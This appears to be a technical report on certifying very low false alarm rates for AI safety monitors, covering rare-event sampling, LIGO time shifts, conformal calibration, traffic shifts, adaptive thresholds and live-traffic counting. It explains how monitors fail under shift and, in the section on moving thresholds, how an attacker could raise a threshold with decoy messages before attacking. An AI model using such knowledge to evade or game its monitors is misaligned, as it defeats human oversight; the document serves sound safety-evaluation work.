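In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favoured hard text. They then corrected the estimates for that rule. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million directly sampled stories, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower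 than direct sampling could reach. When they doubled the length of the runs, some estimates for the rarest text changed by nearly their own size. They conclude that these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting. The method starts many answers with equal weights and, at set points, groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimated probability of the event is the total weight of the finished answers that show it. Liu and colleagues proved that this estimate is right on average for any way of grouping the answers.

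A method that is right on average can still be unreliable in a single run. For one story opening, about 12 in a million continuations were toxic, though this reference figure rests on only about 13 toxic stories among 1,048,576. Each run of the new method used 14,336 stories. Over 40 runs, the two best versions averaged close to the reference figure, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability itself. These versions were only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. In the version with random groups, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero, so someone who ran it once could easily conclude that the model never wrote toxic stories.

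Liu and colleagues then widened the definition of a toxic story after generating the samples. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, while several versions of weighted ensemble sampling were within about 2%. A developer who steered a search towards known kinds of false alarm could similarly miss other kinds.

### A generator of innocent conversations

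All these studies, including the one by Jones and colleagues, estimate how likely language models are to produce rare outputs, and none measures a monitor's false alarms. When the randomness comes from the model's answers, a researcher can draw as many as the budget allows and compute the exact probability of each. But false alarms depend on innocent conversations, which come from the public, and nobody can compute how likely a user is to write a particular message.

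The closest match is *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), which estimates the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top prediction. These probabilities range from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The model's response to each input is fixed, so the problem has the same structure as a false alarm, where a random innocent conversation goes into a fixed monitor. But the inputs in the study were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the models had at most four layers. These simplifications made it possible to check the estimates against about 4.3 billion random inputs, which would be impossible with real conversations from a small company.

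Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. An older method, which recombined parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent, gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the internal activity. They fitted a distribution to it, drew points from that distribution, and moved them step by step towards the event. This reduced the overall bias, but errors varied more from token to token, and some points may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu say that their method is not for formal safety certification.

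To use importance sampling or splitting for false alarms, a developer would need a program that generates each kind of innocent conversation as often as real users write it. A language model trained on past traffic could be a start, and Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of users who write "safe" prompts. But the program would have to be accurate for the unusual conversations that cause false alarms. If it generated virology questions ten times too rarely, the contribution of those questions to the estimated rate would be ten times too low. To check how often real users write such conversations, the developer would need to find perhaps ten of them. If they make up one in 200,000 conversations, that would take about 2 million real conversations, not much fewer than the 3 million needed to certify a rate of one in a million by counting.

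The generator would also produce unusual outputs of its own. When Dorman and colleagues pushed their story model towards hard text, they got strings that repeated "ru" dozens of times, which were fairly likely under the model but which no person would write. A search for high monitor scores could similarly find false alarms that never occur in practice.

The generated conversations also need accurate labels. Pushing a generator towards conversations that a weapons monitor scores highly will produce some that really are about making weapons, and counting these as false alarms would make the estimate too high. Splitting also needs a sign, partway through a conversation, that the final score may be high. The monitor's running score could provide that if it rises gradually, but not if one odd phrase at the end triggers the alarm.

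Developers can still use these methods to find and fix false alarms. For that purpose a generator only has to produce realistic examples, and their frequencies don't need to be right.

### How LIGO measured 608,000 years of noise

Physicists have had more success extending a short record into a very long one. LIGO, an American observatory with one detector in Washington State and another in Louisiana, looks for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space from events such as the collision of two black holes. In September 2015, both detectors recorded a strong signal within 10 milliseconds of each other, the longest a wave can take to travel between them. The physicists needed to know how often noise alone would produce such a coincidence.

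They couldn't block out gravitational waves to record pure noise, so they made a background from the data they had. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *GW150914*, describe the main steps:

1. Shift the times in one detector's record by 0.1 seconds, much longer than a wave's travel time. A wave's traces in the two records no longer line up, so any remaining coincidence is accidental.
2. Run the same search on the shifted records and note how strong the accidental coincidences are.
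3. Repeat with shifts of 0.2 seconds, 0.3 seconds and so on. Sixteen days of data allow about 14 million different shifts, which together make 608,000 years of background.

No coincidence in the background was as strong as the real signal. Because the search sorted signals into three classes, each of which could produce a false alarm, the physicists divided the 608,000 years of background by three and reported a false alarm rate of less than one in 203,000 years. The upper bound at 95% confidence is higher than that. By the rule of three, it would be about one in 68,000 years even if all the shifted records were independent.

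The amount of background data grows with the square of the observing time, because a longer run gives both longer records and more time shifts. *The PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence* (2015) derives this for the search software. With about three times as much data, *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) lowered the upper limit on the false alarm rate for the same signal to one in 1.7 million years.

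The method works because a passing lorry or a faulty part at one site has no effect on the other, about 3,000 kilometres away, and because the speed of light limits the time between a real signal's arrivals at the two sites. The physicists use that limit to decide how far to shift the data. According to *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott, 2016), each site has seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and radio receivers, and a search for disturbances that could affect both sites at nearly the same time found nothing significant. Abbott and colleagues also tested whether different shifts gave independent counts. The variance of the differences between consecutive counts was 1.996, and it would be 2 if the counts were independent.

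Even so, 14 million shifts of the same 16 days provide less information than 608,000 years of new data would. *On the background estimation by time slides* (Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues, 2009) showed that the error of the estimated false alarm rate stops shrinking after a certain number of shifts. *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals* (2019) warns that time shifts don't account for noise correlated between detectors.

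In a second analysis, Abbott and colleagues estimated the probability of such a false alarm during the search at 1.4 in 100 billion, about 14,000 times lower than the limit from time shifts. They assumed that noise was equally likely to resemble any of the expected signals within a group. They couldn't rule out that this assumption was wrong, so they used the limit from time shifts as their main result.

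Two monitors that check the same conversation are more like two detectors in the same building. LIGO once had such a pair at its Washington site, and *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009) explains that time shifts underestimated their false coincidences, because shifting the records removed noise that the two detectors shared. A developer could pair monitor A's score on each conversation with monitor B's score on every other one, and get about a trillion pairs from a million conversations. But these pairs would give a precise estimate only of the product of the monitors' separate false alarm rates. When a crime novelist asks about poison, for example, both monitors may raise a false alarm. Shuffling would separate their scores for that question, so the estimate would leave out the false alarms they share.

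## When the traffic changes after calibration

Developers set a monitor's threshold on existing conversations, then apply it to future ones. Every bound on the false alarm rate relies on the two sets being alike. Shuffled or generated data can't remove the need for this assumption, because next month's users may ask about things nobody has asked about before.

### Setting the threshold by rank

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee and states exactly what the guarantee relies on. The developer scores n innocent cases, called the calibration set. For each new case, the monitor then calculates

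p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is no higher than the target false alarm rate. With 999 innocent cases and a target of 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when at most nine calibration scores are as high as the new one.

The guarantee requires the new innocent case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls in the top ten at most 1% of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores and any quality of monitor, although a bad monitor will catch little at that threshold.

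With n innocent cases, the lowest possible p is 1 / (n + 1), so the developer needs at least 999,999 of them for a target of one in a million. With fewer, the monitor could never raise an alarm.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 999,999 cases, the threshold is the highest innocent score, and there is a 37% chance that the true rate at that threshold is above one in a million. To be 95% confident in the particular threshold, the developer needs about 3 million independent cases, the same number as for the zero-error bound. A larger set allows a lower threshold, which catches more harm:

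| Calibration cases | Threshold for an average of one in a million | Chance that the true rate is higher | Threshold for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Highest score | 37% | None |
| 3 million | 3rd highest | 42% | Highest score |
| 10 million | 10th highest | 46% | 5th highest |
| 100 million | 100th highest | 49% | 84th highest |

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on language models that screen email for phishing and spam. For a target of 1%, it recommends at least 1,000 legitimate emails, about ten times the minimum of 99, because thresholds based on only 100 emails varied too much. With the same margin, a target of one in a million would require 10 million cases.

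Bista and colleagues also found that some models' scores are too coarse for the method. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used only ten different scores. The lowest threshold that met the 1% target gave a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 56%. The next score down gave a detection rate of 89%, but its false alarm rate was 1.5%. They would reject that monitor for a 1% target. Letting the model's answers vary and averaging three of them produced 105 different scores and a detection rate of 73%. To meet a target of one in a million, the monitor would have to give its top score to fewer than one in a million innocent cases.

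The way the developer collects innocent cases can also skew the calibration set. Confirmed innocent emails come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers, and each source over-represents certain kinds of email. If a company calibrates a new monitor on conversations that its old monitor let through, the set will have too few of the innocent conversations most likely to cause false alarms.

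### When one group grows

The overall false alarm rate is a weighted average of the rates for different groups of users:

overall rate = sum over groups of (share of innocent traffic × false alarm rate in the group)

Suppose toxicology students write 0.1% of innocent conversations and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of those. This group alone adds 10 false alarms per million innocent conversations (0.001 × 0.01).

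The monitor may still have passed a fair test at one in a million. If the students wrote only 0.005% of conversations during calibration, they added 0.5 in a million to the overall false alarm rate, and everyone else added 0.4, for a total of 0.9 in a million. If a few universities then sign up and the students' share rises twentyfold to 0.1%, the overall rate rises to about 10.4 in a million, even though the monitor and the way each student uses the service haven't changed.

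A developer can prepare for this if the change in the mix has a known limit. If no kind of innocent case becomes more than B times as common, the false alarm rate rises at most B-fold, because the innocent cases that the monitor flags are one such kind. In the example B is 20, so the rate could have risen to at most 18 in a million. A developer who expects no kind of innocent case to more than double can keep the rate within one in a million by calibrating to one in 2 million, which takes about 6 million cases for 95% confidence.

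But "no kind" includes very narrow kinds, such as a single template in one company's software. A new product feature can also bring in conversations that didn't exist before, and then no value of B is large enough.

Without such a limit, the available guarantee is very weak at strict thresholds. Bista and colleagues state it in terms of the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the share of any kind of conversation. If this distance is ε, the false alarm rate is at most the target plus ε. For a target of 5%, a change in 0.1% of the traffic can raise the rate only to 5.1%. For a target of one in a million, the same change can raise it to 1,001 in a million. Even a change in one millionth of the traffic can double the rate if the monitor flags all the new conversations.

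Verifying that 99.9999% of traffic has stayed the same requires looking at millions of new conversations. A developer who has those conversations could instead count the monitor's false alarms on them.

The two limits can be combined. If all but a share ε of the new traffic stays within the limit B, the false alarm rate is at most ε plus B times the old rate. This is probably the most realistic version, because most traffic changes gradually and a small part of it is new. To certify a false alarm rate of one in a million, that new part must be less than one in a million of the traffic.

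### Thresholds that failed on real users

Measured shifts in the false alarm rate have been large even at lenient thresholds. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four monitors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity, and a simpler one that reads only the text, on four small, older chat models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of ordinary instructions, and measured the false alarm rate on harmless prompts from real users.

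One monitor, MTK, had a false alarm rate between 11.6% and 27.2% on the real users' prompts, depending on the chat model. On a second collection of real prompts, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of monitor and chat model.

Chance explains part of this. The researchers set each threshold on only 200 prompts, which could give a false alarm rate of up to about 9% even without any shift. Most of the measured rates were higher. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples of real users' prompts, its false alarm rate was lower than with Dolly, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the number. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak hardly changed the results, but some mislabelled prompts may remain because the innocent labels in the second collection were assigned automatically.

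MTK and one other monitor were trained partly on other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless prompts. They therefore gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores, so calibrating on Dolly set their thresholds too low for other prompts. A developer who calibrates a monitor on the same kind of data it was trained on can expect the same problem.

Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought MTK's false alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama 2 its average detection rate over twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier detection rate had come from a threshold that flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

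At a 1% setting, no monitor that used internal activity had an average detection rate above 41.6% on any of the chat models, and MTK's average ranged from 12.5% to 36.9%.

Tehabsim and colleagues also found that small errors in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a monitor catches. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama 2, MTK's detection rate rose from 11% to 100% as its false alarm rate increased from 5.4% to 7.6%, or from 27 to 38 false alarms on the 500 harmless test prompts. A developer who raises the threshold slightly to keep false alarms low if traffic shifts may therefore miss most attacks of a particular type.

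The shifts in Bista and colleagues' email test were smaller. They trained BERT, a small language model, for the task and set its threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on innocent emails from the company Enron. The rate was 2.1%, or about 17 of 801 emails, on innocent emails from another collection, SpamAssassin. It was 1.1% when the calibration emails also came from SpamAssassin. GPT-4o's false alarm rate on Enron emails rose from 0.1% to 1.7% when they calibrated it on SpamAssassin instead of Enron. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 1% whether they calibrated it on Enron and tested it on SpamAssassin or the reverse. But nobody could have told from the calibration set which of the three monitors would keep its false alarm rate low.

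### One threshold for every face

The most evidence on how error rates differ between groups comes from face recognition. Most face recognition systems use one fixed threshold and usually can't adjust it to the person in the photo.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports NIST's tests of 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. At a fixed threshold, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. With good photos, false matches were most common among people from East Asia and West and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly.

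Several algorithms from Chinese developers reversed part of this pattern, with low false match rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the training data matter, and that no group is inherently hard to tell apart. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running summary of its tests, also lists under-representation in the training images as a possible cause.

The problem has continued since 2019, although some developers have reduced the differences. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes an algorithm with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 for pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72, more than 200 times higher, for pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Both rates exceed the nominal one, perhaps because people of the same sex, age and country look more alike than people paired at random.

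Grother (2026) reported in a June talk, *Face Recognition*, that false match rates still depend on demographics for most of the algorithms that developers submit to NIST. In one example, NIST searched for each person's photo in a large database, with the threshold set so that 1 in 500 Eastern European women who weren't in the database would falsely match someone in it. At the same threshold, 1 in 16 East Asian women did.

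Part of that roughly thirtyfold gap comes from the database. NIST's description of the test lists about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had more than three times as many chances to match someone similar. The rest comes from the algorithm. An airport in Seoul that bought this system after a trial in Warsaw could get far more false matches than it expected from the trial.

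The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a case in which errors of this kind harmed people. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted customers, and sometimes banned them, because of false matches. US regulators found higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

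Nobody has published a comparable study of AI safety monitors across languages, professions or countries. Given the NIST results, a monitor calibrated mostly on English conversations could have a very different false alarm rate in Hindi, which is a reason to measure that rate before using the monitor on Hindi conversations.

### Calibrating each group

If the false alarm rate is at most one in a million in every group, it is at most one in a million in any mixture of the groups. Calibrating each group separately therefore protects against changes in each group's share of the traffic.

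Setting a separate threshold for each group requires 3 million innocent cases per group. A group that makes up 0.1% of traffic produces that many only after 3 billion conversations, which takes 300 days on the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day. If there are 50 groups and the developer wants 95% confidence in all the thresholds together, each group needs about 6.9 million cases.

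A looser target for small groups takes far fewer cases to confirm. A group with 0.1% of the traffic and a false alarm rate of 100 in a million adds only 0.1 in a million to the overall rate, and confirming the group's rate takes 30,000 cases. But the group's members then face 100 times the advertised rate, and the overall rate rises again if the group's share of the traffic grows.

Separate thresholds also require identifying each user's group. If toxicologists get a higher threshold because their work causes many false alarms, attackers have a reason to pose as toxicologists. NIST recommends setting a single threshold strict enough for the group with the most false positives. This removes the need to identify groups, but the system misses more true cases among everyone else. Neither approach helps when behaviour changes within a group or when a previously undefined group appears.

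### Reweighting old cases

A developer who knows how the traffic has changed can reuse the old calibration set by weighting each case. The weight, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio, is how common that kind of case is now divided by how common it was before. The developer then picks the threshold so that the weighted share of innocent cases above it meets the target.

Suppose a calibration set of 3 million conversations contains 3,000 from toxicology students, and the students' share of traffic then grows. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. The last column assumes that none of the 3 million conversations raises an alarm.

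| Students' share of new traffic | Weight of each student's conversation | Effective sample size | Upper bound at 95% confidence, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (unchanged) | 1 | 3 million | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.8 million | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 280,000 | 100 |
| 50% | 500 | 12,000 | 500 |

In the last row, 3,000 conversations carry half the total weight, and the other 2,997,000 share the rest. The effective sample size understates the problem in the middle rows because it describes the precision of an average, not the worst case. Only 3,000 conversations come from the students, and even if none of these triggers a false alarm, the students' false alarm rate could still be 0.1%. If students write 10% of the new traffic, that would add 100 false alarms per million conversations. The bound grows by the same factor as the weight, so for a clean test, reweighting gives no better guarantee than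 multiplying the old bound by B.

Reweighting is more useful when the calibration set contains some false alarms, because it then shows whether they come from the groups that are growing. It can also lower the threshold if those groups cause fewer false alarms than average.

The weights are usually estimated, often by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and converting its output into ratios. This works best when old and new cases overlap a lot. In Bista and colleagues' email data, a simple classifier identified an email's source with 97.7% accuracy, which suggests that very few emails from one source resemble those from another. Reweighting one source to stand in for another would then depend on a handful of emails. Reweighting also can't account for a kind of conversation that never occurred in the old traffic.

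### Thresholds that move

Another fix is to adjust the threshold while the monitor is in use. Under one common rule, each false alarm raises the threshold by almost a full step, and each innocent case without an alarm lowers it by a tiny amount (the step size times the target rate).

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the step is 0.1 and the target is one in a million. After a false alarm, the threshold goes up by 0.1 and takes about a million innocent cases to come back down. It can't go much above 1, because no case raises an alarm there, or much below 0, because every case does. The total number of false alarms is therefore at most

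target × number of innocent cases + 11,

where 11 is the furthest the threshold can travel, 1.1, divided by the step. Over 11 million innocent cases, there can be at most 22 false alarms. This holds in whatever order the cases arrive and however the traffic changes, so it needs no exchangeability at all.

Raising the threshold after false alarms reduces detection. A burst of ten false alarms from one new app could push the threshold to the top of the scale, and the monitor would then catch almost nothing for about the next million conversations. An attacker could cause such a burst by sending harmless messages that look suspicious, then start the real attack once the threshold is high. A smaller step would make the threshold more stable but allow more false alarms, up to 101 above the target with a step of 0.01.

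The rule also needs someone to decide quickly which alarms were false. If reviewers take a week, the threshold is based on traffic from a week ago. The limit applies to the period as a whole, so all 22 false alarms could fall on the same day or on the same small group of users.

### Methods that refuse to give a threshold

Ordinary conformal calibration always returns a setting, even if the monitor is useless at that setting. Other methods return nothing if the data don't support what the developer asked for.

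*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies such a method to a monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail at a task. A false alarm here is an alarm during a run in which the robot succeeds. The developer sets a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection. The method then looks for thresholds that meet both with 90% confidence on the calibration data, and gives no threshold if it finds none.

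The researchers repeated this 14 times with different tasks held out. For maximum false alarm rates between 15% and 50%, the method gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. The thresholds it did give met both targets every time on new attempts at familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, they met the false alarm target in 40% to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for two methods that always return a threshold.

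That comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two methods, which had to give an answer in all 14 runs, including those where the monitor was probably weakest. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the percentages as trends, because 14 runs are too few for precise rates. A refusal depends only on the calibration data, so it can show that a monitor is too weak for the targets but not that the tasks will change. Even for false alarm targets of 10% or more, a sizable share of the certified thresholds failed after the shift.

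A monitor can also send conversations that look unlike anything in its calibration set to a person instead of classifying them, so that new kinds of conversation don't automatically add false alarms. If 0.1% of conversations on the invented service looked unfamiliar, the company would need people to read 10,000 of them a day, or would have to let them through unchecked.

### When the monitor itself changes

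Things other than traffic can also change quickly after calibration, as Anthropic's biology filters for Claude Fable 5 show. When the model launched in June, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. It expected many false positives but accepted them because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

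Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the filter. In August it reported that the new version cut biology-related fallbacks to an older model by about 85% in its tests. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework now mostly go through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the filter.

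Any false alarm rate measured in June was out of date after this, for several reasons:

- The retrained filter gives different scores, so the old ranking of innocent cases no longer applies.
- The rules changed, so reviewers might now count a block as a mistake that they would have called correct in June.
- The users probably changed too, because a nurse who gave up on Fable 5 in June may come back in August.

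The old upper bound on false alarms still holds if the new filter blocks only things that the old one also blocked, as happens when a developer raises the threshold and leaves the scores alone. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, even if the new filter blocks much less overall. The new filter can block a harmless phrase that the old one allowed, and when the bound is one in a million, a single common phrase is enough to exceed it.

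Bista and colleagues' rule is to recalibrate after any change to the model or its prompt. The developer finishes training, freezes the monitor, scores a fresh set of innocent cases not used in training, sets the threshold, and then deploys the monitor. The rule also covers changes that seem minor. Tehabsim and colleagues found that swapping the example prompts that MTK compares new prompts against could move its detection rate for one jailbreak family on one chat model anywhere between 0% and 100%.

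The developer can rescore stored conversations in a few hours if the monitor reads only what users write. But if the monitor also reads the AI model's answers or internal activity, an update to the model makes the stored records obsolete, because the new model would have answered differently. The developer then has to run the new model on the old questions, and even that doesn't show how users would have replied to the new answers.

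Frequent updates therefore limit how strict a claim a small company can make. With 10,000 innocent conversations a day, it would need 300 days to collect 3 million. If it retrains its monitor or updates its model every two months and restarts the collection each time, it never has more than about 600,000 current conversations. Even with no false alarms among them, it could support an upper bound on the false alarm rate of only 5 in a million.

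## Measuring false alarms on live traffic

A company can keep counting false alarms after a monitor goes into use. As in a test, people need to read only the conversations that raised an alarm. With a strict monitor, that can be a few dozen a day out of millions.

### A ceiling from the flag rate

Write N for the number of cases, A for the number of alarms and b for the base rate. There are (1 − b) × N innocent cases, and at most A of them raised an alarm, so

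false alarm rate ≤ A / ((1 − b) × N) = flag rate / (1 − b).

Suppose the invented service handles 10 million conversations in a day and its monitor raises 30 alarms, a flag rate of 3 in a million. If 100 of the conversations were harmful, the ceiling on the false alarm rate would be 3.00003 in a million. If 1% were harmful, it would be 3.03 in a million. The company therefore needs only a rough estimate of the base rate, which is hard to measure.

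Reviewing the alarms gives a lower figure. If a share w of the alarms is wrong, then

false alarm rate = w × flag rate / (1 − b).

If reviewers confirm 20 of the 30 alarms as real harm, w is one third and the false alarm rate is one in a million.

This is a full count for that day, so the company needs a confidence level only if it treats the day as a sample of how the monitor behaves on such traffic. If the cases are independent, 10 false alarms in 10 million give an upper bound on the false alarm rate of 1.7 in a million at 95% confidence. Treating all 30 alarms as false raises the bound to 4.1 in a million. This higher bound doesn't depend on the reviewers, who could make the first one too low by wrongly confirming alarms.

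The flag rate is a loose ceiling on the false alarm rate when a monitor catches a lot of harm. If the monitor caught 80 of 100 harmful conversations a day, its flag rate would be at least 8 in a million, so the flag rate alone could never be used to establish a false alarm rate of one in a million.

When there are too many alarms to read, reviewers can take a random sample. Suppose a looser monitor raises 5,000 alarms a day, and reviewers read 300 of them and find that 60 are false. The estimate of w is then 20%, and the estimated false alarm rate is about 100 in a million. The upper bound on w is about 24%, so the day's rate was at most about 120 in a million. The sample has to be random because reviewers who start with the highest scores will probably see too few false alarms.

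### What the count leaves out

The count is almost no help in estimating the detection rate. The 20 confirmed alarms could be 20 of 22 harmful conversations or 20 of 2,000. If there were 100, the monitor missed 80 among 10 million unflagged conversations, and a person reading those at random would find a harmful one in about every 125,000. A monitor that had crashed would flag nothing, so the ceiling on its false alarm rate would be zero. A company can guard against this by regularly sending the monitor attacks it should catch.

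Small groups can also have a much higher false alarm rate than the average. If all 10 false alarms fell on speakers of one language, who write 10,000 conversations a day, their rate that day was 1,000 in a million. Reviewers would probably notice such a cluster. But if a group of the same size had no false alarms in a day, reviewers could only bound its rate at 300 in a million.

The count also covers only past traffic, so a new app or an updated model can make it out of date within a week. A regulator who wants evidence before launch can't get it this way, because there is no live traffic to count yet.

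### A chatbot and a few thousand agent runs

A chatbot company with 10 million conversations a day collects 3 million in about seven hours. A monitor that looks for sabotage in a company's internal agent runs may have only 3,000 runs a month to check. At that rate, a month without false alarms gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the false alarm rate, and collecting 3 million runs would take 83 years. Counting steps instead of runs doesn't solve this, because steps within a run resemble each other.

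A weaker claim is usually enough for the internal monitor. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, it raises about three false alarms a month, few enough for a person to investigate each one properly. The same rate on the chatbot would produce 10,000 a day.

The weaker rate becomes a problem if the company wants to treat an alarm as strong evidence. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves sabotage and the monitor detects 80% of those. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 7% of its alarms are correct. Three alarms a month are few enough to review, but after a year in which nearly all were false, the reviewer may stop looking closely.

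### Running the monitor silently

A company can run a monitor silently on live traffic to gather evidence before the monitor affects anyone, as Anthropic did in the shadow deployment of Constitutional Classifiers++. The monitor records when it would have raised an alarm, and people then review those alarms.

If the company stores every score, it can work out from one silent run how many alarms any threshold would have raised. It can choose a threshold using the first week's traffic and count the false alarms in the second week's. A few hours of traffic would include enough conversations for a bound of one in a million, but would over-represent countries where it was daytime, so a full week is safer.

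If no other safeguard is active while a new monitor runs silently, harmful requests get through. If an older monitor stays on, it may end a conversation before the new one has scored it. Some of those conversations are innocent, and the new monitor would probably have flagged them too. The new monitor should therefore score each message before the old one acts.

People also behave differently once a monitor starts blocking answers. A user whose harmless question is refused may rephrase it three times and set off three more alarms, which never happens in a silent run. But a silent run may record several alarms in one long conversation that a blocking monitor would have cut short at the first. Counting conversations with at least one alarm makes the two periods easier to compare but can't remove the difference entirely, so the company should keep counting after the monitor goes live.

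### Bounds for people who check every day

On live traffic, people look at the data every day. If they recalculate an ordinary 95% bound each time and announce success the first day it meets the target, they make the same mistake as a tester who extends a test until the monitor passes.

Sequential bounds allow for this. They hold at every moment at once, so the company can check as often as it likes and stop when it likes. A simple one works like a bet against the idea that the false alarm rate is p or higher. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and picks a lower rate q in advance. For p = one in a million, q might be one in 10 million. Each innocent case then changes the stake:

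- A false alarm multiplies it by q / p, which is 0.1 here.
- An innocent case without an alarm multiplies it by (1 − q) / (1 − p), which is very slightly more than 1.

If the true rate is exactly p, the average multiplier is

p × q / p + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / (1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

If the true rate is higher, the average is below 1. A monitor that breaks the limit therefore gives the bettor a fair or losing game. Jean Ville proved that a stake of 1 in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Once the stake reaches 20, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, however many times anyone has checked the results.

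| False alarms so far | Cases needed if the test size is fixed in advance | Cases needed if people may check at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 3.3 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 5.9 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 8.4 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 11.0 million |

Constant checking requires few extra cases while there are no false alarms, and more with each false alarm. If q were zero, the first row would be 3.0 million in both columns, but a single false alarm would then permanently reduce the stake to zero. The calculation assumes that the false alarm rate is constant and that cases are independent, so ten false alarms caused by one user's hobby would distort the result. Other sequential bounds apply to the average false alarm rate when the rate changes over time.

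### How quickly a rise shows

Live counts can also show that a monitor has got worse. Suppose the false alarm rate rises from one in a million to ten in a million, and the company investigates whenever it sees five or more false alarms in a batch of a million innocent cases. It has a 97% chance of noticing the rise in the first batch after it happens. If the rate stays at one in a million, about 0.4% of batches would still prompt an investigation.

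| Innocent cases | Time for a clean test at one in a million | Time to notice a rise to ten in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million a day | 7 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 1 million a day | 3 days | 1 day |
| 100,000 a day | 30 days | 10 days |
| 10,000 a day | 300 days | 100 days |
| 3,000 a month | 83 years | 28 years |

The largest service processes ten such batches a day, so its rule would prompt about 13 needless investigations a year. It has enough traffic to use a stricter rule based on a whole day's count. It expects 10 false alarms a day at the old rate and 100 at the new one, so a limit of 30 separates the two rates almost perfectly.

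These times don't include reviewing the alarms. The company can count alarms immediately, and on the day with 30 alarms, the same rise would have produced about 120. But a group of attackers sending 90 detectable requests would also have raised the total to about 120, so someone has to read at least a sample of the alarms to tell which happened.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

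Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed a sequential method for noticing when an AI model in use has begun to make more errors. It is meant for situations where human labels are scarce and unlabelled cases are plentiful. The method, PPRM, works as follows:

1. Before launch, it estimates the model's normal error rate and an upper bound on it.
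2. At each later step, people label a few new cases and a second AI model labels many more. PPRM combines the two into an estimate of the current error rate.
3. It averages these estimates since launch and calculates a lower bound on the true average that holds at all times at once.
4. It gives a warning when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound from before launch by more than a set tolerance.

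The second step corrects for the labelling model's mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

machine-labelled error rate on the unlabelled cases + (true error rate on the human-labelled cases − machine-labelled error rate on those same cases).

Suppose the machine labels imply an error rate of 8% on the unlabelled cases. On the cases that people labelled, the machine labels imply 7% but the true error rate is 10%. The machine labels are 3 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 8 + 3 = 11%. This estimate is right on average however bad the labelling model is. A better model makes it less noisy, and PPRM can give less weight to a poor model's labels.

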